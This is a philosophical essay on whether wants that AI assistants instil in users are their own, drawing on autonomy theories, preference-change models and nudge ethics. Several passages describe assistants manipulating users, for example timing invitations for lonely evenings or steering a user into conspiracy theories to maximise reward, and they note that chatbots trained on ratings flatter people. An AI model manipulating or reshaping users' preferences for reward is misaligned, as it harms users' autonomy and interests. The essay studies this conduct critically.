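Crisp's remark about the student suggests another test, which is whether a person would still accept her want if she knew how it arose. John Christman developed a test of this sort in 1991. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions, which in plainer words are these:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had.
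2. Her lack of resistance did not depend on anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational, and she isn't deceiving herself.

Suppose Mara learns that her assistant mentioned the choir because she plays choral music while she cooks. She probably wouldn't mind. Now suppose she learns that it waited three weeks, until an evening when her sister had cancelled a visit, because lonely people say yes more often. She might well be furious. On Christman's test, the wish to sing is hers in the first case and probably not in the second, although it could feel the same in both.

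Aylsworth uses the test to argue that bypassing someone's reasoning needn't violate their autonomy. In one example, Samantha has tried everything to stop smoking and goes to a hypnotist, who succeeds by exploiting an unconscious fear. She asked for this and would accept how it was done, although Crisp's view seems to imply that the hypnotist undermined her autonomy. In another example, Ricardo tells a news site that he wants to read a wider range of opinions but doesn't do it. The site then shows him advertisements that subtly suggest that well-read people are sexy, and he starts reading more widely. Aylsworth thinks Ricardo might be either grateful or disgusted, and that his autonomy depends on which reaction he would have. Most manipulative advertising would still fail the test, because few people would accept someone else's profit as a good reason for tampering with what they want.

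One weakness of the test is that the reflection can be entirely hypothetical. A review of Christman's later book, *The Politics of Persons*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that people could pass while living "in the deepest dogmatic slumber", never having asked themselves what a good life is. They would pass as long as they wouldn't have rejected their commitments if they had reflected on them.

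The answer can also depend on when we ask. After a year in the choir, Mara has friends there and may forgive almost anything that led her to them. But the process she is judging helped produce that forgiveness. Christman's test is whether she would have resisted while the want was developing, so we should imagine telling her about the process on that lonely evening, before she had friends in the choir to lose.

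A person can reject the history of a want that is plainly his own. A man might love gardening but have taken it up only because his former wife nagged him into it. If he could watch that happening again, he would resist, because he can't bear to owe her anything. But he has grown roses for thirty years, and his love of gardening is his own.

The e-book experiment came close to trying the test on real people, since a few readers gave up their book after learning that it was sponsored. But some of them probably just concluded that the book was worse than the chatbot had made it sound. Disclosure can make people correct a belief about the thing they want or reject the way they came to want it, and an observer can't tell which happened from the choice alone.

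### Wants that bypass a person's judgment

Alfred Mele, an American philosopher, considers desires that bypass a person's capacity to assess them. Bales (2024) retells his best-known example in *Against Willing Servitude*, a paper on whether it would be wrong to build AI systems that want to serve us. Ann and Beth are philosophers. Ann works extremely hard, while Beth works less and is thriving in her own way. The dean wants Beth to work more, so he has her hypnotised until she is Ann's psychological twin in every relevant respect.

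Beth now loves hard work and approves of loving it, exactly as Ann does. They would be equally autonomous if autonomy depended only on how a person's desires fit together now, but most people think the dean has seriously damaged Beth's autonomy. Mele's explanation is that Ann could examine and revise her values as she acquired them, while the dean bypassed Beth's capacity to do so and left her unable to shed her new values. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he makes an exception for people who arrange the bypassing themselves, so Samantha remains autonomous after seeing the hypnotist.

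It is hard to say how much bypassing is too much. A child's first values don't pass through her judgment, because she has little yet, but nobody concludes that all adults' values are alien. Mele can reply that the child had no developed capacity to bypass. But adults also pick up wants from the smell of bread, a tune in a shop, or whatever is at the top of a list. None of these wants bypasses their judgment completely, and people can drop them quite easily. If the test disqualifies only wants that a person can't shed, it rules out what the dean did but allows almost everything an assistant is likely to do. A well-timed message might give Mara a want that she could drop if she tried, but she may never think to try.

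Bypassing doesn't fully explain what is wrong in Beth's case. If a knock on the head had made her industrious, it would have bypassed her judgment just as completely, but she wouldn't be following somebody else's plan. Bales accepts that outside causes don't in themselves impair autonomy, even when the cause is another person. To explain what does, he draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that manipulation and coercion "subject the will of one person to that of another".

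### Informing, persuading and manipulating

An assistant can affect what Mara wants by *informing* her, that is, telling her true things that bear on her decision, for example that the choir meets on Tuesdays, costs £90 a term and takes beginners. It can also try to *persuade* her by openly giving her reasons to join and leaving her to weigh them. It might say that she has talked about wanting company and that most beginners at this choir stay.

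*Manipulation* means influencing someone's wants or choices by misleading or bypassing her judgment, and choosing that method because it works. Telling Mara there is one place left when there are ten would be manipulation. So would holding the message back until her sister cancelled, even if every word of it was true, because the timing was meant to catch Mara when she would judge badly.

This is close to a definition that Aylsworth takes from Shlomo Sher. Sher counts a marketing tactic as manipulative if the marketer intends it to motivate people by undermining their normal way of making decisions, through deception or by exploiting a weakness. Requiring intention is a problem when the tactic comes from software. Suppose a company trains an assistant to win acceptances, and the assistant learns to send invitations on evenings when people are lonely because they accept more often then. Nobody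 at the company may have planned this or even know about it. It would be strange to say that Mara was manipulated if a marketing manager chose the evening but not if the choice resulted from training. It should be enough that training selected the method for its effect on her.

Some people doubt there is a real distinction to define. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on AI alignment, argues that we tend to call an influence "counsel" if we like it and "manipulation" if we don't. Even plain facts change what people want, and on this view, our sense that manipulators interfere with free will depends on imagining uncaused choices, which don't exist.

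But the distinction doesn't require uncaused choices. The earth's magnetic field and a magnet hidden under the table both move a compass needle, but only the magnet makes the compass a worse guide to north. Similarly, a false claim that the choir has only one place left makes Mara's decision a worse guide to whether the choir suits her. The comparison works less well if she is acquiring a new end, because there may be nothing for her judgment to be right or wrong about. The essay is also right that there are hard cases in between. A good teacher plans carefully how to change a student's mind, and "you'd be brilliant at it" might be encouragement or flattery.

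A rough check is to imagine the assistant adding its honest reason for sending the message. "The choir takes beginners" works just as well with "I'm telling you because you might not have known" added, but probably not with "I'm telling you tonight because you're lonely and more likely to say yes."

Under this definition, manipulation is not always wrong. Samantha's hypnotist bypassed her judgment at her request, so Aylsworth distinguishes manipulation from wrongful manipulation.

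### Working towards a value one can't yet see

Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, argues that a person can autonomously acquire a completely new end. This may seem impossible. If Mara judges singing by the values she already has, it will look like a means to something else, and she would already need to love singing to judge it as an end in itself. Callard's answer is *aspiration*, the process in which a person works to acquire a value that she can't yet fully grasp.

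Someone might take a class in classical music because she suspects that there is something wonderful in it that she can't hear. She finds the symphonies long and promises herself chocolate for staying awake. Unlike a student who only wants an easy grade, she would give up the chocolate if it stopped helping her to love the music. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard calls a reason like hers *proleptic*, or anticipatory. One side of it makes sense to her now, such as the chocolate or the wish to be like a teacher she admires. The other side is the real value of the music, which only the person she is becoming will fully understand. She knows that her present appreciation is defective and wants to improve it.

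A teacher can help form a want without imposing it. DemystifySci's *become your future self* quotes Callard's remark that aspirants are "characteristically needy people", because they can see that their ideas of what is valuable fall short. The teacher supplies what the student lacks, but the student does the work and uses the teacher to do it, whereas Beth did no work to become industrious.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, objects that her aspirants seem to have only an intellectual respect for what they pursue, and no desire for it. Most people who take up music enjoy some of it from the start, and we could more simply say that they partly grasp its value and want more. That seems true of Mara, who already likes listening to choirs. Her first rehearsal could be fun as well as a step towards something she doesn't yet understand.

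Before anyone mentions singing, however, Mara isn't aspiring to it. She has no sense that she is missing anything, so an assistant can't claim to be helping with a project of hers. It can only give her the idea, and aspiration begins if she takes it up. By January she might be learning to read music and asking the assistant to find recordings of the alto line. It would then be helping her as a teacher does, with work she directs.

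A want can become a person's own without aspiration. People fall in love with the sea in an afternoon, with no effort, and we still consider the love theirs.

### Choosing as something people have to practise

Even if all of Mara's wants were her own, she could lose something by having an assistant anticipate them. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people use perception, judgment and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He accepted that someone who let others choose his plan of life might end up on a good path and out of harm's way, but he asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. He also imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and say prayers. He thought it would be a considerable loss to replace people with these machines, even though he considered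 the men and women of his day stunted.

Mill's comparison with muscles is a claim about psychology, and he offered no measurements. It is plausible for choices that a person can learn from. If Mara picks a pottery class and hates it, she finds out that she doesn't like working alone, and she will choose better next time. If an assistant had ruled out pottery without telling her, she would have avoided three bad evenings but missed that lesson. Choosing a brand of coffee teaches her much less, so she loses little by letting the assistant do it.

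Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* similarly distinguishes technologies that propose options from those that decide for us. A recommender system that predicts our taste still lets us choose, but we only select from what it offers and get less practice thinking of things ourselves. A system that acts for us may remove that practice altogether. The essay concedes that people can keep their judgment at another level. Pilots still know how to fly although the autopilot does most of the flying, and Mara could exercise some judgment by deciding what her assistant may do.

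In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) apply this kind of worry to assistants that *intercept* a person's initiatives, meaning that they anticipate and carry out what she might otherwise have started herself. They think people become who they are partly by finding ways to connect their different impulses over time. An assistant that predicts those impulses well could interrupt this process in two ways. It might keep catering to a person's existing preferences until she finds it hard to notice that she wants something different, which they call the "essentialist self 2.0". Or it might exploit the fact that people change by continually finding new things to hold her attention.

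The first danger affects even a cautious assistant. Schiller and colleagues cite a definition from Iason Gabriel and others under which an assistant acts in line with its user's expectations and avoids surprising her. That is a sensible way to stop software from imposing on people, but an assistant that followed it strictly would give Mara more recordings and never mention the choir, because she has never shown any sign of wanting to sing.

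They also ask whether someone can fully own a plan that an assistant made, or even carried out, based on her past behaviour. If Mara's new hobby goes badly, she may say it was the assistant's idea. These arguments are about what could happen, and the paper has no data on people who use such assistants. Friends and parents also sometimes act before a person has formed a want of her own. A friend who always had what Mara would want next ready before she thought of it would be exhausting, but she could at least ask him to stay away for a while.

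### Four cases

We can compare the tests by applying them to four ways in which Mara might acquire a new want.

- **A friend's suggestion.** Ines, a colleague who sings in the choir, says "come on Tuesday, you'd love it". Mara thinks about it, goes, and wants to go again.
- **A playlist.** A music service notices that Mara never skips choral music. Over six months it replaces her folk songs with Tallis and Byrd, and she comes to want that music every evening.
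- **A targeted advertisement.** A singing school shows Mara the words "find your people" on the evening her sister cancels, because its software predicts that she will be lonely. She wants to enrol.
- **An unasked booking.** Her assistant reserves a free trial place at the choir, puts it in her calendar and tells her plainly what it has done. She goes because it is there. Six rehearsals later she loves singing.

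In the table, "yes" counts in favour of the want being her own.

| Test | Friend | Playlist | Advertisement | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She approves of the want (Frankfurt, Dworkin) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she doesn't know about the timing | Yes |
| She would accept how it arose (Christman) | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Depends on Mara |
| It didn't bypass her judgment (Mele) | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
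| She worked towards the value (Callard) | Once she takes it up | No | Not yet | Once she takes it up |
| She did the choosing (Mill) | Yes | Hardly | Yes, at a bad moment | Not at first |
| Nobody manipulated her | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The tests give the same result only for Ines. Even her suggestion would be manipulation if she had falsely told Mara that the choir was counting on her.

The playlist does well on the tests of approval and history but badly on those of effort and choice. Mara never decided to become a person who listens to Byrd. But people acquire an accent or a fondness for their mother's cooking in much the same way, and these are as much their own as anything is. Mill's argument gives us little reason to say that her taste for Byrd isn't hers, but a better reason to worry about someone who gets her music, reading and hobbies this way and is out of practice at looking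 for them. Christman's verdict could change if the service had favoured Byrd because those recordings were cheaper for it to play.

The tests disagree most about the advertisement. Mara is glad that she wants to sing, so Arrington would say the want is hers. She could easily have closed the page, so Mele's test doesn't rule it out either. The want probably fails Christman's test, because she would have resisted it if she had known why she was seeing those words that night. Crisp would add that she can't weigh a reason she doesn't know about. Christman and Crisp seem right here, since her approval depends on not knowing what the school did. The use of her data is only part of the problem. Holmen (2023) argues in *Is it getting too personal?* that personalised advertising threatens autonomy no more than generic advertising does. A poster that plays on everyone's loneliness at Christmas works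 in a similar way, except that personal data lets the school choose the right evening.

The booking is harder to judge, because Mara's want can be her own even though the decision to book was not. After six rehearsals she knows the music, the chairs and the altos, and she could stop whenever she liked. Her love of singing by then is as much her own as if Ines had invited her. But she hadn't chosen to give up that first Tuesday, and she had no wish to sing when the assistant made the reservation. She may have given it permission to book things, but that is a separate matter. A want that becomes her own in March can't have authorised a booking in January. If the assistant had only mentioned the choir, she might have ended up with the same want and would also have made the decision herself.

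## Which preferences an assistant should serve when it can change them

In January, Mara would rather spend Tuesday evenings at home than in a cold church hall with strangers. If her assistant books her into rehearsals there, by March she would hate to miss one. The booking would go against what she wants in January but fit what she wants in March. Telling the assistant to serve Mara's preferences doesn't settle whether it should make the booking, because the booking affects which preferences she has.

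Most methods for aligning AI systems treat a person's preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines what goes wrong when they aren't. In one example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant that had learned to maximise her satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health, because that pleases her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied with a result that would have horrified her earlier self.

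### A decision process with changing preferences

Engineers often describe a system that acts over time as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system takes an action, the world changes, and a fixed rule called the reward function scores the result. The system tries to get the highest total score. Carroll and colleagues let the scoring rule change along with the person. Their version has five parts, which in Mara's case would be these:

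- The *state* is her outward situation, such as what is in her calendar.
- The *preference state* is everything in her mind that affects how she would score an action, including her tastes, beliefs and mood.
- The *actions* are what the assistant can do, such as staying silent or booking a place.
- The *transition rule* gives the chances of each next state and next preference state, depending on the current ones and on what the assistant does.
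- The *reward functions*, one for each preference state, score every action in every situation.

The assistant can therefore change Mara's preferences in the same way it changes her calendar. Each preference state also assigns a score to her whole life, including the times when she has other preferences. In January, Mara has a view about how she should spend her Tuesdays in March, and in March she has a view about how she should have spent them in January.

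A *policy* is a complete plan for what the assistant does in each situation. If one policy is best according to every preference state the person could reach, the assistant can follow it. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no such policy exists. Someone then has to decide which of those preference states count when comparing policies.

### Bob, Diana and the same numbers

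Their main example is Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it stops, he goes back to his old outlook. He scores each step like this:

| What the assistant does | Bob's original preferences | Bob's preferences as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Does nothing | +10 | −100 |

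Suppose the assistant scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, then adds up the scores. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob still has his original preferences, and each later one scores +100.

Two steps of influence: −100 + 100 = 0, against 20 for doing nothing

Three steps of influence: −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, against 30 for doing nothing

So with more than two steps, the assistant scores highest by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Over ten steps, it scores 800 if it does this and 100 if it leaves him alone. But judged by Bob's original preferences alone, turning him into a conspiracy theorist scores −1,000 over those ten steps.

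If Bob really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could have given a lower first score. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores until the total favored him again, and so on without end. Adding the scores together makes sense only if a point means the same to both versions of Bob, and we have no obvious way to check that.

They then tell a different story with the same scores. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She hates the nudge, but once she has energy she wants the trainer to keep nudging her, even when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana. No rule based only on the scores can do both, because the scores are identical. We treat the cases differently because we think exercise is good for Diana and conspiracy theories are bad for Bob,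 and that judgment has to come from outside the model.

### Judging Mara's Tuesdays

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose scores count. We can apply the main ones to Mara by giving her three ways to spend ten Tuesdays: at home, at the choir, or playing the phone game with a free prize every night. These scores for a single evening are invented:

| Mara's preferences | Home | Choir | Game |
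|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| After taking up the choir | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| After taking up the game | 0 | 0 | 9 |

To keep the sums simple, suppose that one evening of singing or playing is enough to change her preferences. The totals for ten Tuesdays are then:

| Whose scores count | Home | Choir | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara at the start | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Mara at the time | 20 | 54 | 81 |
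| Mara at the end | 20 | 60 | 90 |

If the assistant judges by Mara's starting preferences, the choir is worth nothing, so it leaves her at home. This apparently cautious rule can also trap her. Suppose Ines gets her singing anyway. An assistant that still serves the preferences Mara had in January then has a reason to fill her Tuesdays with other things until she loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Measuring her preferences again later may not help, because if the assistant has kept them from changing, the new measurement will match the old one.

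Serving the preferences a user starts with doesn't even rule out influence. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is miserable.

An assistant that judges by Mara's preferences at the time, or by her final preferences, will favour the game over the choir. A desire to play the game, like a longing for her own kitchen tiles, is strong and easy to satisfy. Judging by final preferences is more dangerous because it leaves out any objection she had along the way. An assistant that judged by Bob's final preferences would influence him even if it had only one step.

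Carroll and colleagues make the most cautious proposal. They would allow a policy only if it does at least as well as inaction by every preference state the person could reach. Mara's choir fails because it scores 0 by her starting preferences, while an evening at home scores 2. The game fails too. Only leaving her alone passes, as it does for Bob and Diana.

The rule still permits some changes. If Mara already wants company, a rehearsal might score 4 instead of 0 by her starting preferences. The choir would then beat staying home by those preferences and by the ones she would have if she came to love singing, and the two would tie by the ones she would have as a game player. The rule would therefore allow the choir as a new means to the company she already wants, though it ruled it out as a new end. Oddly, if Mara as a game player would score a rehearsal at −1 because it clashes with the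 nightly prize, the rule would forbid the choir, even though the assistant never introduces her to the game and she never becomes a player.

The assistant could instead judge by the preferences Mara would have had if left alone, which a trial with a no-contact group could estimate. If there is a 12 percent chance that she would have come to love singing by herself, a rehearsal is worth 0.12 × 6 = 0.72, and an evening at home is worth (0.12 × 1) + (0.88 × 2) = 1.88. The assistant would again keep quiet. This standard allows for natural change, but it does not count anything good that Mara would not have found without help. A stricter version forbids the assistant to alter the course of her preferences at all, so the assistant could hardly mention the choir.

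One could also pick a single authoritative set of preferences, such as those of a fully informed Mara, but that brings back the problem of finding such a judge.

### How far ahead the assistant plans

Some researchers hope to avoid the choice by making assistants short-sighted. An assistant that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action has no reason to change what Mara will want next week. Carroll and colleagues agree that this removes some incentives, but it leaves others. A short-sighted system will choose a misleading headline because it gets a click now, while a system that plans ahead may avoid it because it disappoints the reader afterwards. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly for that reason.

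Planning far ahead is also dangerous, because it can reward an assistant for changing its user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case with two preference states and no way back from the second. If the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, an assistant that adds up scores as they occur and plans far enough ahead will always do best by causing the change, because the gain eventually outweighs any early loss.

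Existing training methods resemble some of these rules. Recommender systems that plan ahead usually learn from clicks, which reflect what users want at the time. Companies train chatbots partly on ratings that people give after reading an answer, when it may already have influenced them. On one interpretation, this means judging by final preferences, which would help explain why chatbots flatter people. The comparison depends on simplifying assumptions, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody designed these methods to change what users want.

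### Experiences that change what a person values

To fill in the tables above, someone must know how Mara would score a rehearsal once she loved singing. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some experiences nobody can know this in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes such experiences as teaching a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and changing her core preferences or goals. Falling in love for the first time and becoming a parent are examples.

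According to *Transformative Decision* (2018), Paul thinks that imagination, other people's testimony and scientific research all fail to supply the missing knowledge. That seems too strong if Mara only needs to know whether she would enjoy herself. Gilbert and Wilson's speed daters predicted their enjoyment better from one stranger's rating, though they could have learned little from it about what the date would be like.

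But more testimony can't solve the problem Paul's argument raises. Suppose nine in ten beginners say they are happy in the choir after a year. Their reports are good evidence of how Mara would feel as a singer, but they all come from people who now sing. They don't show why her preference in January for evenings at home should give way to the preferences she would have as a singer.

Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Mara can ask herself that about the choir, but her assistant can't answer it by predicting that she would like the result. Joining a weekly choir also changes most people much less than becoming a parent does. They gain a hobby and some friends, and their deepest values stay the same.

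Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued for *nudges*, ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing options. They proposed that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that this test gives no single answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy either way. If Mara became a singer, she would be glad that her assistant had spoken up, but she would also be perfectly content with its silence if she stayed at home.

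### Weighing past, present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. In Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes the answer he reached in his book, which is to treat a person as a group of selves with different values. Whoever is choosing now should choose on behalf of the whole group, giving each self some weight:

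value of a life = (weight of present self × its score) + (weight of future self × its score)

Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, applies this to nudges. Suppose a man without children scores his present life at 12 and life as a parent at 8. If he adopted, he would score life as a parent at 128. He gives his present self three times the weight of his future self:

Parent: (3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 128) = 38

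Child-free: 12

By this calculation he should adopt, although he would currently rather not, and Pettigrew concludes that a government could legitimately nudge him towards it.

In a second case the man scores a child-free life at 120 and life as a parent at 128. Parenthood would make him gloomier about everything, so that he would then score his life as a parent at 12 and the child-free alternative at 8. He prefers to be a parent both before and after, and a test that only asked for his approval at both times would allow the nudge. Weighting gives a better answer:

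Parent: (3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 99

Child-free: 120

Pettigrew's method does well here because it counts how much each self values the life, as well as which life it prefers. But that is a weakness when an assistant can choose which future self to create. In the first case, the man should adopt unless he gives his future self less than a thirtieth of the weight, because 128 is such a large number. With the same weights as before, Mara's evenings come out like this:

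Home: 2

Choir: (3/4 × 0) + (1/4 × 6) = 1.5

Game: (3/4 × 0) + (1/4 × 9) = 2.25

The assistant should therefore leave the choir alone and get her to play the game. Pettigrew would repeat the calculation afterwards, but by then her present self would be the game player and would get most of the weight, so the calculation would favor the game by a wider margin.

Mara could avoid this result by giving the game player almost no weight. Pettigrew allows people to give less weight to selves they don't recognise themselves in, and none to selves whose values they find morally abhorrent. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory then gives little guidance. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that once retired he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew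 favours Fernando's present self, partly because Fernando is psychologically closer to it. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and would want to give to charity later. The same reasoning would commit her to the portraits, although siding with her more generous future self seems at least as reasonable.

Most people, including Mara, have never set such weights. Pettigrew thinks a nudge can still be legitimate if there is strong evidence that the person would set her weights in its favour, given the chance. If there is no fact about how she would set them, he opposes the nudge, because a powerful actor would then be shaping her ends. He is mainly thinking of governments, but extends the worry to anyone with great power over a person's life. A company whose assistant handles Mara's mail, money and evenings seems to have that kind of power. Pettigrew's distinction also matches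 the one between people who would take to a choir however they came across it and people whose answer depends on the invitation.

### Limits on how an assistant may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, don't try to pick the right set of preferences. They think AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and that a rule requiring every preference state's approval would usually end in doing nothing. Instead, the system should pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being within limits on how it may change her. They propose five:

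- *Inner coherence*: the system shouldn't set her short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values against one another beyond some tolerance.
- *Reflective endorsement*: at the end of the period, she should not look back on what happened with more than a set amount of dissatisfaction.
- *Bounded influence*: her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a baseline.
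- *Epistemic integrity*: any factual errors behind her preferences should not get worse.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

These limits fill a gap in Carroll and colleagues' model, where Mara can score what the assistant does but can't directly object to the way it changes her. The limit on factual error would stop an assistant from telling her there is one place left when there are ten. The last limit favours a free trial over a paid term, since the assistant can't be sure she will like singing.

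Bounded influence is the most precise of the five. At each step, the system compares the preferences it expects her to have with those it would expect under the baseline:

gap = distance between her expected preferences with the assistant and under the baseline

The gap between how much a user wants something and how much they would have wanted it without the assistant must not exceed one limit at any step, and the gaps added together must not exceed another. Suppose we measure how much Mara wants an activity each week from 0 to 10, and that she would have stayed at 0 without the assistant. Her interest in the choir rises to 3 and stays there for twenty weeks, so the gaps add up to 60. Her interest in the phone game rises to 8 for three weeks and then falls back to 0, for a total of 24. If the limits are 8 for any week and 30 in total, the phone game is acceptable, but the choir exceeds the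 total limit.

A lower weekly limit would stop the craze, but it wouldn't solve the problem with the choir. Because the gaps accumulate, any lasting change eventually uses up the budget, however slow or good it is. The weekly limit in Kanwal and Tran's formula also restricts the size of the gap, not how quickly it opens, though they present it as a limit on speed. Mara could therefore go from no interest to the maximum in a single week. To limit speed, a designer would have to compare each week's gap with the one before.

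The formula also compares expected, or average, preferences. An assistant with an even chance of making Mara love singing or dread it might leave her average preference unchanged, so the gap would be zero. It would be safer to measure how far her preferences could end up from the baseline in either direction.

### Who sets the baseline

Kanwal and Tran let others choose the baseline and all the limits. They suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. For Mara, the baseline could be silence, a plain notice about the choir, or what Ines would have said to her over lunch. The choice of baseline affects how much influence the same message seems to have, as in the trial with three groups.

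A company that chooses its own baseline would be tempted to compare each new assistant with last year's version. It could then find only a small shift in users' preferences each time, even if those preferences changed a lot over ten years. Once nearly everyone has an assistant, even an honest company will find it harder to say what people would want without one.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, provide a good example of how a baseline can hide influence. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing relationships with a language model. Some talked to a model that remembered their earlier conversations, some to one with a summary of a questionnaire they had filled in, and some to one with no personal information. Over the five days, their views of how competent, useful and close to them the model was changed more because they kept using it than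 because it was personalised. Personalisation did make a difference to how people sought advice and shared information. If a company used the impersonal model as its baseline, it would subtract the effects of regular use and count only the rest as influence. (The study had no group without a chatbot, so some of the shared change may have come from answering the same questions every day.)

Silence is not automatically the right baseline either. Kanwal and Tran point out that some people would stay addicted without intervention. Mara's baseline may be another year of empty evenings. Limiting how far the assistant can move her from it would keep her from good company as much as from manipulation, so choosing a baseline already involves a judgment about which changes would be good for her.

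### Whether the later self can approve the change

Reflective endorsement raises the same problem as Frankfurt's test. Kanwal and Tran ask Mara to judge the change after it has happened, and an assistant that changes her wants may also change which wants she approves of. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) notes that someone's earlier and later selves can differ in these higher-order preferences too.

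Pettigrew gives an example adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would avoid that risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love that particular child and be glad she had them. That later gladness is still a bad reason not to wait because, though sincere, it comes from a bond that only her choice created.

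Later approval therefore can't justify a change by itself. Later regret is much better evidence. If Mara still wishes the assistant had left her alone after it has had a year to persuade her, something has probably gone wrong. So it is reasonable to use reflective endorsement as one limit among several, as Kanwal and Tran do, as long as nobody treats passing it as permission. Their version measures endorsement on a fixed date, though, and a company could choose a favorable one, such as the week after the Christmas concert.

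### Measuring influence and training against it

To enforce any of these limits, a company has to detect when preferences have changed, which is hard to do by asking people. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people saw the instructions they had written for an AI system about 22 months earlier, and 92 percent agreed that these still represented their preferences. Their preferences may have been stable. But people in the choice-blindness experiments often accepted and defended choices they had never made, so the *PRISM-X* participants might also have accepted old instructions that no longer fit. A better test would have participants write new instructions before seeing the old ones.

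Researchers have also tried to train systems not to shift preferences. In 2022, Carroll and three colleagues penalised recommender systems for moving simulated users' preferences away from where they would otherwise have gone. They could run the same simulated user twice, with and without the system. Mara either has the system or doesn't, so they would have to estimate how her preferences would have developed in the other case.

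*Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested whether ordinary training already discourages a related harm, which it calls disempowerment. The term covers answers that could leave a user with distorted beliefs, values that aren't authentically their own, or actions that don't fit their values. Companies often train chatbots with a *preference model*, a separate system that predicts which answers people would prefer. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write several answers to each prompt and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. The more answers it writes, the more strongly this procedure favours whatever the preference model rewards.

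A standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not strongly favour disempowering answers, but it sometimes selected them when alternatives without that risk were available. The prompts were artificial, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in real use. The researchers warn that training on ratings that mostly measure people's satisfaction at the time may not reliably reduce the problem. A company could collect ratings months later instead, but by then the assistant would have changed some raters' preferences.

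## What permission an assistant needs before it acts

Suppose joining the choir would suit both the preferences Mara has in January and the ones she would have in March. Her assistant still has to decide whether to ask her before it books anything. The fourth premise of the case for anticipation is that the assistant can act on a predicted want without asking and still respect her authority over her own life. Authority here means having the final say, which people have over choices such as their haircuts even when they choose badly.

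### A seller that never makes a mistake

The best argument for acting without asking comes from Cass Sunstein's *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014). It discusses *predictive shopping*, in which a seller uses data about people's past choices to send them things they haven't ordered, and charges them. Sunstein thinks that whether to let someone else choose depends largely on how much trouble it is to decide and how much harm mistakes do. A perfectly accurate seller would remove both the trouble and the mistakes. People would get exactly the books they were going to want without having to shop for them, so it seems that the seller should send the books without asking.

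No real assistant is perfect, but we can use the same two costs to work out when it should ask. Acting unasked is cheaper when

chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake < cost of asking

Suppose a question takes up 10p worth of Mara's attention. If the assistant orders coffee she doesn't need, she loses perhaps 50p, because she will drink it eventually. If it is wrong about coffee one time in twenty, the average loss is 2.5p an order, so it should buy the coffee without asking. A term at the choir costs £90. If the assistant paid for that without asking, she would lose 90p on average even if it was right 99 percent of the time, which is nine times the cost of the question. It would have to be wrong less than once in 900 times to make paying without asking the better choice, and nobody can predict unformed wants nearly that well.

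Asking can lead to mistakes too, since Mara may turn down a choir she would have loved. But the assistant can make that less likely by giving her the relevant facts, and she still makes the decision.

If the assistant's predictions were perfect, this sum would always come out in favour of acting, but it would still leave out Mara's authority. A pollster who could predict every citizen's vote without error would not be entitled to fill in their ballots. Sunstein himself adds that, as Mill thought, choosing helps people learn and develop their own preferences and values, which can be a reason to let them choose.

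Sunstein also asked just under 500 Americans about predictive shopping, telling them that the seller's algorithm was more than 99 percent accurate:

| What the seller would send | Would enrol | Approved of the seller doing it automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 41% | 29% |
| Household goods | 32% | 38% |

Most people turned down even a seller whose algorithm was nearly perfect. For books, support was also 12 points lower when the seller enrolled people itself, although the algorithm was just as accurate. That suggests some people cared about being asked as well as getting the right books.

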